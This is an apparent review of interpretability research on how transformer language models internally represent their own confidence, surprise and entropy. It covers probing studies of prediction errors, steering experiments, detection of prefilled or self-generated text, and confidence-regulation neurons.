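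A linear probe then learns to predict the labels from the hidden states at one layer, using Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 collection. The final score is the partial rank correlation between the probe's output and the actual loss, controlling for confidence and vector length. Using confidence in both the labels and the scoring could in principle create a spurious result. Carmichael tested for this by fitting the regression on a separate set of documents. In four models, the scores changed by at most 0.017.

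### GPT-2 through the controls

The preprint first appeared in April 2026, and a later revision changed many of the numbers. The table shows how much of the probe's correlation with the loss remained as Carmichael added controls. It gives figures from both versions of the preprint for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the revised figures for two other models.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M, first version | GPT-2 124M, revised | Qwen 2.5 7B, revised | Pythia 410M, revised |
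|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Confidence and vector length | 0.282 | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, vector length and entropy | 0.196 | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Confidence makes by far the largest difference, and vector length adds almost nothing to it. Entropy then removes 27% of what was left in GPT-2 and 57% in Qwen, so part of what the probe found beyond confidence was the shape of the output distribution. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5, the other half may be on one other token or spread over thousands. The average loss is higher when it is spread over thousands, and the output alone is enough to tell the two cases apart.

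The average share of about 60% that Carmichael attributes to confidence (57.7% in the first version, from 13 models) excludes entropy. The share ranged from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. With entropy included, it rises to 59% for GPT-2 and 84% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael's main score for comparing models also controls only for confidence and vector length, so some of the information it counts as hidden could be computed from the output.

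A partial correlation of 0.289 means the probe accounts for about 8% of the variance in loss ranks that the controls leave unexplained. For Qwen, with entropy included, the figure is about 1%. These effects are small, even considering that no predictor could get near 100% because the loss depends on a token that has not yet appeared.

However, they are not simply noise. Carmichael also replaced the linear control with a small neural network that predicts the loss from confidence and vector length. GPT-2's score was 0.319, so a nonlinear relationship between confidence and loss doesn't explain the remainder. Simple statistics of the hidden state, such as the share of active entries, had partial correlations between −0.110 and −0.002, so finding the remainder requires a learned direction. In GPT-2, this direction is almost perpendicular to the one along which hidden states vary most, and the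 ten directions of greatest variance together capture only 3.7% of it.

### A control trained on the last layer

Confidence and entropy only summarize the output distribution, whereas the final hidden state determines all of it. Carmichael therefore trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the final hidden state, and also controlled for its prediction. If the probe at layer 8 of GPT-2 found only information that this network also extracts, its partial correlation should fall to about zero. It fell to 0.099 in the first version and to 0.140 in the revision. The spread between probes in the revision was only 0.008, so random differences between probes do not explain the change between versions, and the result must depend on some detail of the procedure.

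The first version also reports that a probe on the last layer itself kept a partial correlation of 0.077 after the same control, so the control is incomplete. This 0.077 must come from information in the last layer that the network failed to extract. Most of the 0.099 at layer 8 could have the same explanation. At layer 0, after a single block of computation, the partial correlation was already 0.065.

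Carmichael got stable results on Qwen 2.5 7B using networks with 64 to 512 hidden units, so network size is probably not the problem. The problem might be the training target. The network learns to predict the whole loss, and confidence accounts for most of what is predictable about the loss, while the probe concentrates on the rest. It would be fairer to train a second probe on the final hidden state, with the same labels as the first, and then measure how much adding layer 8 improves its predictions.

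### How a middle layer can hold more than the last

Even so, information can be readable in the middle of a transformer and not at the end. Each block adds its output to the hidden state, so a later block can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative, or make a small signal hard to read by adding a much larger one. Training rewards the final state only for producing good next-token logits, so other information need not stay readable there.

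Suppose one part of a model favours "Oslo" as the next token and another part favours "Bergen". One entry of the middle hidden state is 1 when the two parts disagree and 0 when they agree. Later layers choose one token and give it a probability of 0.9 whether or not the parts disagreed, and a block near the end resets the entry to 0. Mistakes may be more common after a disagreement, but a probe could detect the disagreement in the middle hidden state and not in the final one or the output.

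The last layer may still contain the information. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the final state almost always identifies the whole prompt, so someone with the model could run the prompt again and find the conflict. But a simple probe can't read the information from the last layer.

It is harder to explain why the model would fail to use such a signal itself. Suppose that conflict and agreement are equally common, and that the winning token is right 85% of the time after a conflict and 95% of the time otherwise. The model could then output probabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 in both cases. If we count only whether the winner was right, this would lower the average loss from 0.325 to 0.311 nats. Training favors this change, but the gain is so small that a model with limited capacity may lower its loss more by using its weights for something else.

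Another possibility is that the probe learns how the model's confidence goes wrong on one kind of text. Carmichael tested GPT-2's Wikipedia probe on other collections without retraining it. The probe scored 0.539 on Python code but only 0.086 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages used to train GPT-2. The probe seems to add little to the model's confidence on text like its training data. This result comes from only one model, though. On C4, another collection of web text, probes for seven other models kept 45 to 75% of their scores.

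### Does the architecture decide?

Carmichael's boldest claim is based on the Pythia models, which share their training text, tokenizer and type of optimizer. Their learning rate and batch size vary with model size. In the table, "heads" are the parallel units that make up each attention block.

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads | Controls: confidence and vector length | With the last-layer control too |
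|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicate texts removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and the others score between 0.21 and 0.38. None of the three matches the others at any layer. Nonlinear probes help only slightly, reaching 0.139 for the 410M model and 0.172 for the 1.4B model on held-out test text. Carmichael calls the low scores "observability collapse" and argues that the combination of 24 layers and 16 heads causes it under Pythia's training.

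No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so these data cannot show which of the two matters, if either. Carmichael acknowledges this and offers no mechanism. The thresholds also come from the data. A score of up to 0.15 counts as collapsed, and the healthy range for Pythia models begins at about 0.21 because the lowest healthy model scored 0.208. Gemma 3 4B, which is not a Pythia model, scored 0.191, between the two thresholds.

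The significance test is weaker than it looks. It compares each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight Pythia sizes with the remaining six models, leaving out the copy trained on deduplicated data. The 24-layer pair has the largest gap, so p = 1/28, or 0.036. But the two lowest-scoring models would have the largest gap whichever models they were. The relevant probability is the chance that those two would have the same numbers of layers and heads. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also match in this way, so that probability is 2/28, or 0.07. Including the copy lowers Carmichael's p-value to 0.012. The copy repeats an architecture already in the test, so it adds little evidence about architectures in general, but it makes it less likely that the low score at 1.4B was an accident of one training run.

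Saved checkpoints show how the scores changed during training in two models with hidden states of the same size. After 256 training steps, the 1B model scored 0.315 and the 1.4B model scored 0.297. By step 16,000, both had dropped below 0.15. The 1B model recovered to finish at 0.246, while the 1.4B model finished at 0.106, even though it predicted text better. Carmichael concludes that training first creates the signal and then, in some architectures, erases it.

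However, the 1.4B model was back up to 0.214 at step 64,000 before falling to 0.125 by step 128,000. If training had stopped at step 64,000, both models would have counted as healthy. The standard deviations in the preprint, often below 0.01, cover only the variation from the probe's random starting weights, not the much larger variation between checkpoints.

The early high scores also have a less worrying explanation. At step 256, the 1B model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 1,425, compared with 20.6 at the end, so it could hardly predict text. A probe could predict the loss better than the model's confidence did by using simple regularities that the model hadn't yet learned to use. As the model learns to use them, its output probabilities come to reflect them and the probe has less to add. A low score at the end of training may then mean that the output probabilities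 already reflect most of what a probe could find. Checking whether confidence alone predicts the loss better in the "collapsed" models would help decide between the two explanations.

Other model families show that the numbers of layers and heads cannot fully explain the scores. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters score between 0.21 and 0.28. Llama 3.2 scores 0.286 with 1 billion parameters but 0.091 with 3 billion. Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states with 4,096 entries, yet they score 0.313, 0.240 and 0.093. Carmichael attributes such differences to the training recipe and describes the comparisons between families as observational, since the models differ in many ways at once. The paper's title, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, is therefore stronger than the results support.

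A score near zero can come from the way the probe was trained, as a result on C4 shows. When Carmichael trained the probes directly on C4, six of seven models scored between −0.046 and 0.047 on C4 itself. But in five of those six, the probe trained on Wikipedia scored between 0.151 and 0.191 on the same text, so the hidden states evidently contained a usable direction that training on C4 did not find. Carmichael suggests that C4 gives noisier labels and treats the failure as a sign that the method does not produce spurious signals. Probe training could also explain the low scores of the collapsed models.

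Ahdritz and colleagues' probes on Pythia 1.4B scored 0.87 within narrow bands of output entropy. The probes predicted a larger model's confidence, not the loss, so this result is compatible with Carmichael's, but Pythia 1.4B clearly retains some readable information beyond its own entropy. No one appears to have independently replicated Carmichael's experiments yet.

### Errors that only the probe flags

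A probe with a small partial correlation could still be useful if it flagged errors that a confidence check would miss. Carmichael tested this on SQuAD (questions about a given passage), MedQA (medical exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), using chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The probes had been trained only on Wikipedia text. Carmichael averaged the probe's score and the model's confidence over each answer's tokens, then used each average separately to flag the most suspicious 20% of answers, and counted the wrong answers that only the probe flagged.

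In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, these made up 10.9 to 13.4% of all wrong answers. In the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini, they made up 6.6% and 4.1%.

One in eight is about what a random score would achieve. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, as Qwen 2.5 7B did on MedQA. If confidence flags 200 answers and 140 of them are wrong, it misses the other 260 errors. A monitor that flags a random fifth of the answers will catch about 52 of these, which is 13% of all the errors. Carmichael did not compute a random baseline for the question-answering tasks and claims only that the probe and confidence flag different errors.

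For ordinary text, the preprint does compare the probe with a random score, counting every token with above-median loss as an error. On GPT-2, with 20% of tokens flagged, the probe alone caught 14.9% of errors, while a random score would catch 13.0%. With 10% flagged, the probe caught 10.8%, against 8.1% for a random score. These are gains of only about two or three percentage points. On Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that had supposedly lost the signal, the probe still caught 11.6% of errors with 20% of tokens flagged.

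Using both monitors also means checking more answers. Two monitors that each flag 20% of answers can flag up to 40% between them, and someone willing to check that many could instead use confidence alone to flag 40%. At every flag rate Carmichael tested on these tasks, flags from confidence were correct more often than flags from the probe. The probe also did little to detect confident errors, the kind that worry people most. For false answers that the model gave with high confidence to TruthfulQA questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in the three models.

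### Adding to confidence and beating it

A probe that is worse than confidence at finding errors can still improve detection when the two are combined. Suppose confidence correlates with the loss at −0.7, the probe's score correlates with the loss at 0.5, and the two correlate with each other at −0.5. Confidence alone accounts for 49% of the variance in the loss and the probe alone for 25%, so confidence is the better choice if only one can be used. But the probe's partial correlation with the loss, controlling for confidence, is 0.24, and together they account for 52%. Liang and colleagues also found small gains of this kind when they added hidden-state features to token probabilities.

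A probe that clearly beats confidence must contain information that confidence lacks. Saying that a probe beats confidence is therefore a stronger claim than saying it adds to confidence, and evidence against the stronger claim doesn't show that the probe adds nothing.

Roy and colleagues tested the stronger claim on seven models' answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. They compared how well probes and a confidence score could tell right answers from wrong ones. The probes used hidden states from the end of the question and the first few positions of the answer. The confidence score was the probability of the whole answer, adjusted for its length.

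| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. The paper's text gives six such models and a largest gap of 0.157, but its table shows five and a largest gap of 0.101.

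The probes' scores come from the best layer and the best of five positions, which helped them, but other features of the design held them back. With 500 questions and five-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from about 400 examples, whereas Carmichael used roughly 270,000 tokens even for the smallest GPT-2. Roy and colleagues also reduced each hidden state to between 97 and 184 directions of high variance before training the probe. If useful information lies mainly in directions of low variance, as it did in Carmichael's GPT-2 results, this step may have discarded much of it. The results show that confidence beats a probe trained this way, but a better probe might close the gap.

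They also leave open whether the probes add anything, because the comparison doesn't combine the two scores. Pythia 1.4B had the best probe of the seven, although it is one of Carmichael's collapsed models. Without a control for confidence, much of that probe's success may just reflect the model's confidence.

Roy and colleagues see a different advantage in probes, which can flag a likely error before the model has produced any of its answer. But once the model has processed the question, its output distribution for the first token of the answer is available along with the hidden state. Confidence in that token would be the natural baseline. The paper's baselines use the whole answer instead.

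The evidence that probes work best at this early point is also weak. For Pythia 1.4B, AUROC fell from 0.663 at the end of the question to 0.580 four tokens later (p = 0.012), and for Qwen it fell from 0.630 to 0.601 (p = 0.038). The paper says that the Pythia result survives a Holm correction for seven tests, but that would require a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

### Detecting a wrong step in the context

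In one setting, probes detected errors much better than output probabilities did. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The wrong answer could be, for example, off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Each problem also had a version without the error, so its difficulty could not reveal whether an error was present.

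Goel and colleagues tested a linear probe in five setups with Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and one of the setups had extended reasoning switched on. The probe distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five. They compared it with six measures of uncertainty in the output, such as average entropy, the lowest confidence in the response and the gap between the two most likely tokens. None of the AUROCs they show for these measures exceeded 0.70, and the AUROC for peak entropy was exactly 0.5 in the standard models shown.

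The output probabilities reveal little about such errors because their entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, which has little to do with whether the earlier text is true. If an earlier step wrongly gives 48 apples instead of 47 and the next step is to double them, "96" is as predictable as "94" would have been after the correct number. The probe therefore finds information that the output probabilities miss, but that information is about the context rather than the predictability of the next token.

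The margin is also somewhat inflated, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. In the model with extended reasoning, one entropy measure had an AUROC of 0.308. Goel and colleagues count values below 0.5 as uninformative, but reversing the ranking gives 0.692, and a classifier trained on the same examples would have learned to reverse it.

It is less clear how the models detect the wrong step. At the last token of the prompt, the probe was at chance before the first layer because clean and corrupted prompts end with the same token. A single layer then raised AUROC by 0.38 to 0.41. One layer seems too little to redo the arithmetic, so at that stage the probe may be picking up cues such as an odd unit or an unusually large number. Goel and colleagues report that detection also worked on kinds of error the probe wasn't trained on, so it probably doesn't rely on a separate cue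 for each kind. However, they generated all the problems from twelve templates, and errors that models make on their own may look different.

The same probes performed near chance at predicting whether the model would recover from the planted error or carry it through to a wrong answer. A probe can detect corruption perfectly and still fail at this if its output is equally high for every corrupted problem. These probes were trained to detect corruption, and one trained on the final outcome might do better, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about the outcome.

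Goel and colleagues also used the probe to intervene during the calculation, without altering the hidden states directly. When the probe flagged an error, the model generated several versions of the next step, and the system kept the one whose hidden state the probe rated least likely to signal an error. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no right answers wrong. Telling the model to recheck its work, or having it regenerate the suspect step, made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected. Roy and colleagues had steered the hidden states along probe directions, which corrected none of the wrong answers.

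## Does the model keep a record of how surprising the last token was, and does it act on it?

Hidden states contain a readable signal of how surprising the recent text was. In Llama-3.1-70B, raising this signal makes the next prediction less certain and lowering it makes the prediction more certain, so the model seems to act on it. It is less clear whether the signal reflects the last token in particular or the difficulty of the last stretch of text.

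### The logit of the token just read

Drori describes the simplest evidence in a short post, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. Suppose Llama-3.2-1B reads "Vänern is the largest lake in". At "lake", the model gives every possible next token a logit, including "in". Drori used least squares to fit a linear map that estimates, from the hidden state at "in", the logit that "in" received one position earlier. R² was above 0.6 in the second half of the model's 16 layers, except the last.

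Despite the post's title, the map does not estimate how accurate the coming prediction will be. It concerns the previous prediction, whose outcome the text has already settled. It also recovers a logit, which is not quite the same as input surprisal. In nats,

surprisal(x) = log Σ exp(logits) − logit(x)

If "in" and one other token both have a logit of 10, and all other logits are far lower, the surprisal of "in" is 0.69 nats. If every other token has a far lower logit, the surprisal of "in" is almost zero, although its logit is still 10.

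Token identity and frequency could explain part of the result. If common tokens get higher logits on average than rare ones, a map can predict the logit fairly well by identifying the token and returning its usual logit. But this should already work in the earliest layers, where the current token is easy to read, and Drori singles out the later ones. The later layers therefore probably add information beyond the token's identity, and fitting the map on many occurrences of the same token would show how much.

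### Does this explain the memory for training order?

Drori ran the experiment because of a surprising result that Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) report in *Fresh in memory*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about the person. They then asked new questions about these strings and averaged the hidden states for each set. Along one direction at layer 13, the six averages lay in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished strings in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including strings the probe had not been trained on.

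Drori guesses that recent training data has lower loss, so a record of past accuracy would also indicate recency. This is plausible because each random string was three tokens long, and a model that has learned a string well can predict its later tokens from its first. The probes worked especially well at the string's last token and at the end of the question.

However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues had tested similar explanations. In a model fine-tuned on two sets, they balanced the probe's training data so that both sets had the same joint distribution of output entropy, highest logit and five other output statistics. At eight of the last ten positions, this lowered accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random. They also balanced statistics of earlier tokens and of sampled continuations. Balancing the continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points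 at most positions, but a strong signal remained.

Probes also distinguished the first set from the last even after 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, which removed the difference in recency. Their accuracy was about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Differences in loss between the sets should have largely disappeared by then, so a record of past accuracy probably doesn't explain most of the effect, though it may contribute.

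### Curves of surprise and entropy

Drori's map estimates one number from one small model. G. and Lindsey looked for a whole family of related quantities in Llama-3.1-70B, using the binned averages described earlier. At "in" in the lake example, the quantities are as follows:

| Quantity | What it measures at "in" |
|---|---|
| Input surprisal | How unlikely "in" was, given the prediction at "lake" |
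| Entropy of the last prediction | How spread out the prediction at "lake" was |
| Excess surprise | Input surprisal minus the entropy of the last prediction |
| Surprisal of the previous token | How unlikely "lake" was |
| Output entropy | How spread out the prediction at "in" is |
| Entropy of the following prediction | How spread out the prediction will be one token later |
| Running averages | Surprisal or entropy averaged over the tokens before or after "in", with nearby tokens counting most |

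For every quantity, the averages at layer 21 formed an ordered curve with either 20 or 40 bins. The curves also kept similar shapes across many layers. In the base model, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, the shapes stayed similar from about layer 10 to layer 60. When the chat model processed its own answers, they changed more sharply around layer 20.

These curves cannot show that the states record each quantity separately. In a difficult passage, the last token and the one before it both tend to have high surprisal, and the running average tends to be high too. A state that encoded only how hard the passage is to predict would therefore give an ordered curve for all three. To isolate the last token's effect, one could compare positions with the same running average but different surprisal for the last token.

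### Different directions for the model's own text

G. and Lindsey computed the averages for three combinations of model and text: the base model on web text, the chat model on the same web text, and the chat model on answers it had written itself in chat format. They compared the resulting curves using cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Cosine similarity between averages at the same surprisal shows whether two curves run in the same directions, while CKA compares only their shapes, so rotating a curve doesn't change the result. Suppose that, as surprisal increases, only the first entry of the hidden state rises in web text and only the second rises in the model's own text, both in equal steps. The cosine similarity is 0 and the CKA is 1. A probe that had learned to read surprisal from the first entry would be useless on the model's own text, even though the second entry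 contains the information.

On web text, the two models' curves largely agreed, with cosine similarities at layer 21 between 0.33 and 0.74 for every quantity except the entropy of the last prediction (0.07). When the base model on web text was compared with the chat model on its own answers, the cosine similarities were all negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. CKA in that comparison was at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities, all but the entropy of the last prediction (0.16) and the surprisal of the previous token (0.23). However, the paper's main text reports CKA values of only 0.2 to 0.5, so it is uncertain how well the curves' shapes are preserved.

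That comparison changes the model, the kind of text and the format at once. As a control, G. and Lindsey kept the chat model and the conversation format fixed and replaced the assistant's answers with answers from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The curves for the two sets of answers were still nearly orthogonal. They conclude that authorship, rather than formatting, causes the difference.

The averages could also point in different directions because they contain different kinds of token, which the control does not rule out. When a model reads its own answers, its entropy is close to zero at most positions, so the few positions with an entropy of 1 nat may be unusual ones, such as the start of a new point in a list. In another model's answers, an entropy of 1 nat may occur in the middle of ordinary sentences. Matching the tokens as well as the entropy would test this explanation.

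### Models are more certain when continuing their own text

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median output entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. Low surprisal on its own answers would be expected, because the tokens were sampled from the model's own probabilities, but sampling does not guarantee low entropy, meaning predictions concentrated on a few tokens.

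Web text and chat answers differ in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, and measured each model's entropy on every model's answers. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect isn't simply due to one model's answers being easier for all five to predict. Placing the text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further. The same held when they told all five models to write as a pirate or as a scientist.

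The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from several stages of training, the base model had essentially no gap. A gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, but only in the assistant's turn. Elsewhere the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended the gap to the user's turn and to text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards widened it.

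G. and Lindsey describe this as implicit recognition, but the entropy measurements alone could have a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer in one style could predict text in that style with less uncertainty, without representing who wrote it. Their experiments on surprise suggest one such mechanism, in which familiar text contains few surprising tokens and the lack of surprise lowers the entropy of later predictions.

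### How a surprising token changes the next prediction

The base model already shows something like this mechanism. G. and Lindsey generated continuations of web text at several temperatures. Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so a low temperature favours likely tokens. As the text grew longer, the base model's output entropy stayed about level at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at higher ones. But low-temperature text may also become more conventional or repetitive, which would make it easier to predict even if the model kept no record of surprise.

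They therefore ran a more controlled test. In a fixed context where the model's output entropy was H, they appended a single token, choosing it from 20 different ranks in the model's prediction. If the token's surprisal was S and the entropy of the following prediction was H′, the results roughly fitted

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the excess surprise relative to H, *a* is the sensitivity to it, and β is the change when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. Rearranged, the relation is

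H′ ≈ (1 + β − a) · H + a · S

If β is zero, the new entropy is a weighted average of the old entropy and the surprisal of the latest token. Entropy therefore falls gradually over a run of unsurprising tokens and rises after a surprising one.

The sensitivity was similar for the chat model on 20 chat contexts, the chat model on 50 web passages and the base model on the same 50 passages. But β was strongly negative in chat and near zero in the other two conditions. Take an entropy of 2 nats and, purely for illustration, set *a* to 0.2 everywhere and β to −0.4 in chat:

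| Surprisal of the appended token | New entropy, web text (β = 0) | New entropy, chat (β = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

In both settings, a more surprising token leaves the model less certain. In chat, however, entropy falls even after a token with 5 nats of surprisal.

G. and Lindsey do not establish why β is so negative in chat. One of their ideas is that post-training makes the model more confident on assistant answers, so those answers contain fewer surprising tokens, and this lowers entropy further. The added confidence could contribute to β, but the feedback through surprise could not, because β is the change that remains when the surprise is as expected.

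The strongly negative β in chat may be specific to the start of an answer. Tokens sampled at temperature 1 have an average surprisal of H, so the relation gives an average new entropy of (1 + β) · H. With β at −0.4, ten such steps would reduce the entropy to 0.6% of its starting value, so β can hardly stay that negative over many consecutive tokens. G. and Lindsey report taking the chat measurements at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a companion paper on the same model, G. (2026) notes that the first token of an answer has high entropy under any system prompt. Entropy would naturally drop sharply once that token has settled how the answer begins. However, the candidates in the one chat example that G. and Lindsey illustrate are "were", "lived" and "built", which look like the middle of a sentence. Measuring β at several points in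 chat answers, and at the start of web passages, would separate the effect of format from the effect of position.

The fitted sensitivity also needs some caution, because both sides of the relation are divided by H. For example, one context might have an entropy of 1 nat and another 4 nats, while in both the appended token has a surprisal of 2 nats and the new entropy is 2 nats. The points are then (1, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), which lie on a line with a slope of 1, although the surprisal never varied. Pooling contexts can thus create a relationship that doesn't exist within any of them. The appended tokens also differ in meaning, and some words allow more continuations than others.

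### Steering surprise and steering entropy

Steering avoids the problem of comparing different tokens, because it changes the hidden states while keeping the text the same. G. and Lindsey pushed the states at layers 0 to 39 towards the average state for each bin of input surprisal. Pushing towards high-surprisal bins raised the output entropy, and pushing towards low-surprisal bins lowered it. They saw this in contexts with different starting entropies (ten contexts at each level), both with averages from the base model and with averages from the chat model's own text.

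They report no comparison with random pushes of the same size. But pushing in one direction made the model's predictions more certain and pushing in the other made them less certain, which would be unlikely if the pushes merely disrupted the model. This is fairly good evidence that later computation responds to the surprisal curve.

By contrast, steering along the whole range of the output-entropy curve hardly changed the model's actual entropy. A plot of output change against target entropy had a slope of 0.011 in chat and 0.035 in web text, compared with the slope of 1 it would have had if the output had followed the steering exactly. This suggests that the middle layers carry an estimate of the coming entropy that the later layers don't need to form the output distribution, whereas the later layers do use information about recent surprise.

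This contrast is the most interesting result in the paper, but the two tests used different layers and strengths. Pushes at successive layers accumulate unless later blocks cancel them. The surprisal test used 40 pushes, each half the distance to a bin, for a total of 20 such distances. The entropy test used 17 pushes, each one and a half times the distance, for a total of 25.5. By this rough count, the entropy steering was not weaker overall, so weakness probably doesn't explain why it failed, though stopping at an earlier layer might. The count also suggests that both tests may have produced states far outside the normal range. The obvious next step is to repeat both tests at the same layers with smaller pushes.

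Steering forty layers at once also cannot show which components turn surprise into higher entropy. G. and Lindsey leave that mechanism open, and they did not test whether it involves entropy neurons, which adjust how concentrated a prediction is. They asked simple questions, such as how vaccines work, and did not test the harder settings in which people now use these models, where a model's own text alternates with web pages, files and the output of other programs.

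### Interrupted plans

A surprising token can also conflict with what the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey gave the chat and base models eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For every prompt, the chat model's answers concentrated on fewer topics than the base model's. The chat model seems to settle on a topic before it writes its first token.

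They then forced an answer to begin with a few words such as "Haggis is". These words came from the chat model's own answer to a specific prompt, "Describe haggis", so they suited its style. For all eight topics, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher with the open prompt, where it would often have chosen another food, than with the specific prompt. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the abstract and the caption of the relevant figure agree on this direction.) In the base model, the specific prompt gave the higher entropy, so the vagueness of the open prompt alone is unlikely to explain the chat model's result.

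### Detecting inserted text

If later layers can use surprise to detect unexpected text, it could also help a model answer when someone asks whether its text has been altered. Chat models have some ability of this kind. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) found that Llama3-8b-Instruct could reliably distinguish its own writing from people's, while its base model could not. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues), six frontier models looked for a passage that another model had changed in their stories. They found it more often than chance, though success varied greatly depending on which model wrote the story and which changed it.

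G. and Lindsey investigated how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reaches such a verdict. They told the model that researchers might have written the beginning of its answer, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether the beginning had been written for it. When they inserted an opening on a specific topic, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics.

G. and Lindsey then took the stored vectors for "Think of a food", which later positions attend to, and replaced them with those for "Describe haggis", so that the inserted words matched the apparent request. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had answered the open prompt without any inserted text, the same replacement made it deny writing an opening that it had written itself. This worked in all eight topics, though in some only at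 certain points of the answer. The replacement still worked after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it, so the model seems to compare the answer with the question only when it has to judge whether the opening was prefilled.

To check whether this comparison uses the record of surprise, they split the replacement's effect on the attention output into two parts, one within the space spanned by all their entropy and surprisal averages and one perpendicular to it. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, and adding only the perpendicular part reproduced the full effect. The information about the intended topic therefore affects the verdict through directions perpendicular to those for surprise and entropy.

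Those directions may still play a role in judgements about authorship. The late replacement didn't change the inserted words or any surprise they had caused, so it could only show how information from the question affects the verdict.

G. found that steering had a large effect on a related judgement, in which the same model read a one-sentence news summary and said whether it had written it. Without steering, the probability of "Me" averaged 0.85 for the model's own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. G. then steered layers 0 to 28 along the main direction of the curve for the entropy of the following prediction. Steering strongly towards low entropy raised the probability to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, and steering strongly towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Entropy directions that barely affect output entropy may therefore still affect other behaviour, although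 this test used a different quantity and more layers than the entropy steering above.

The push changed how likely the model was to answer "Me", but it did not make the model better at telling its own summaries from human ones, since both ended up with the same probabilities. In ordinary use, low entropy is not enough to produce that answer either. The model has very low entropy on famous texts it has memorized, such as the Declaration of Independence, yet it almost never claims to have written them.

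The effect also came mostly from the tokens before the summary. Steering only those tokens raised the probability of "Me" for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's own tokens never produced a "Me" verdict on human text, and strong steering in either direction made the model deny writing its own summaries. When G. kept only the part of the direction that lay in the span of the averages for a running average of past entropy, about 90% of the steering effect remained. For this judgement, the model seems to respond more to the predictability of a longer stretch of context than to that of any one token.

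## Which parts of the network adjust the model's confidence, and how?

Some neurons in the last layer change how confident a prediction is while hardly changing which tokens it favours. A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside a feedforward block, after the nonlinear function. Its value, the activation, multiplies a fixed vector of output weights, and the block adds the result to the hidden state. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds. Entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, while token frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies. The evidence is most detailed for GPT-2 Small and more limited for newer models.

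### Entropy neurons

Katz and Belinkov (2023) and, independently, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had unusually large output weights but seemed to have almost no effect on the logits. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights and should have shrunk these unless they were useful. Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing these neurons' activations changed the output entropy more than increasing other neurons' activations did, and named them entropy neurons.

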